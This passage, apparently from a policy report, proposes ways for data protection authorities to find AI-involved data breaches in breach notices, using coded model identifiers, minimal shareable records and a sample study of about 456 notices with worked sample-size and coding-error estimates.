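Analysts could find a pattern without knowing the model's name. An authority could give each model version a random code and keep the list of names confidential. If analysts saw the same code in, say, twelve reports, someone with permission could then look up the model and contact its developer. This would protect vendors fairly well, although a rival might guess the model if the authority published figures for a code that appeared in only one or two products.

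Confidentiality rules can also stop authorities from exchanging reports. A full breach notice may describe weaknesses that the company hasn't fixed, or include employees' names. Matching would require only a much shorter record with the event number, the date, the codes for the product and model, and a phrase such as "sent customer data to an outside address". This record would normally contain no personal data and little that would help an attacker. Authorities would still need legal permission to share it, and if the law left sharing optional, records would be missing wherever a government declined.

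### A study of 456 notices

The examples above use invented numbers because nobody has measured how many AI-involved failures the existing records hide. A data protection authority could find out by checking a random sample of its own breach notices:

1. Two coders independently read each notice and record the cause, using nothing else.
2. The authority asks the organisation whether an AI system took part, what it did, which product it was and when the event happened.
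3. Where an AI system was involved, the authority asks the vendor for the model and version, and asks the developer about any suspected model-level cause.
4. The coders record the cause again with the new information, and the authority compares the two results.

The sample size depends on how common these cases are and how exact the answer needs to be. The standard formula is:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

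If AI was involved in about 5% of breaches, estimating that share to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence would take a sample of about 456 notices. The Dutch authority receives nearly a hundred times as many in a year. If only 60% of organisations answered the questions, the authority would have to contact about 760, and it should check whether those that didn't answer had different kinds of breach.

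Coding mistakes could matter as much as the sample size. If the coders wrongly recorded AI involvement in 2% of the breaches that didn't involve AI, the estimate would rise by almost two percentage points. The coders who tested Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy agreed well but far from perfectly, so a third person should settle disagreements.

The study would also show where the cause is lost from the record. If the assistant appeared in the notice but not in the category, the cause was lost when the notice was coded. If the organisation knew about the assistant but wasn't asked, adding a question to the form would fix the problem. If the organisation had to ask its vendor, or the vendor had to ask the developer, the organisation lacked the information when it reported. The authority could also calculate the conditional entropy before and after the follow-up, though small samples tend to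 underestimate it because they miss some rare causes.

A sample of 456 notices would contain only about 23 AI-involved breaches, too few to study their causes closely. If half of the 23 had a model-level cause, the margin of error on that share would be about 20 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 96 AI-involved breaches, or about 1,900 notices at the same rate. It would take less work to have a language model search all the notices for signs of AI and to check an extra sample of those it flagged. The random sample would still be needed to estimate how many cases the search missed.

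A sample of breach notices cannot include failures that nobody had to report. The authority could ask the same organisations about recent near misses and AI failures that leaked no data, but their answers would depend on what they remember and are willing to disclose. Developers' and vendors' logs would be a better source for those cases.
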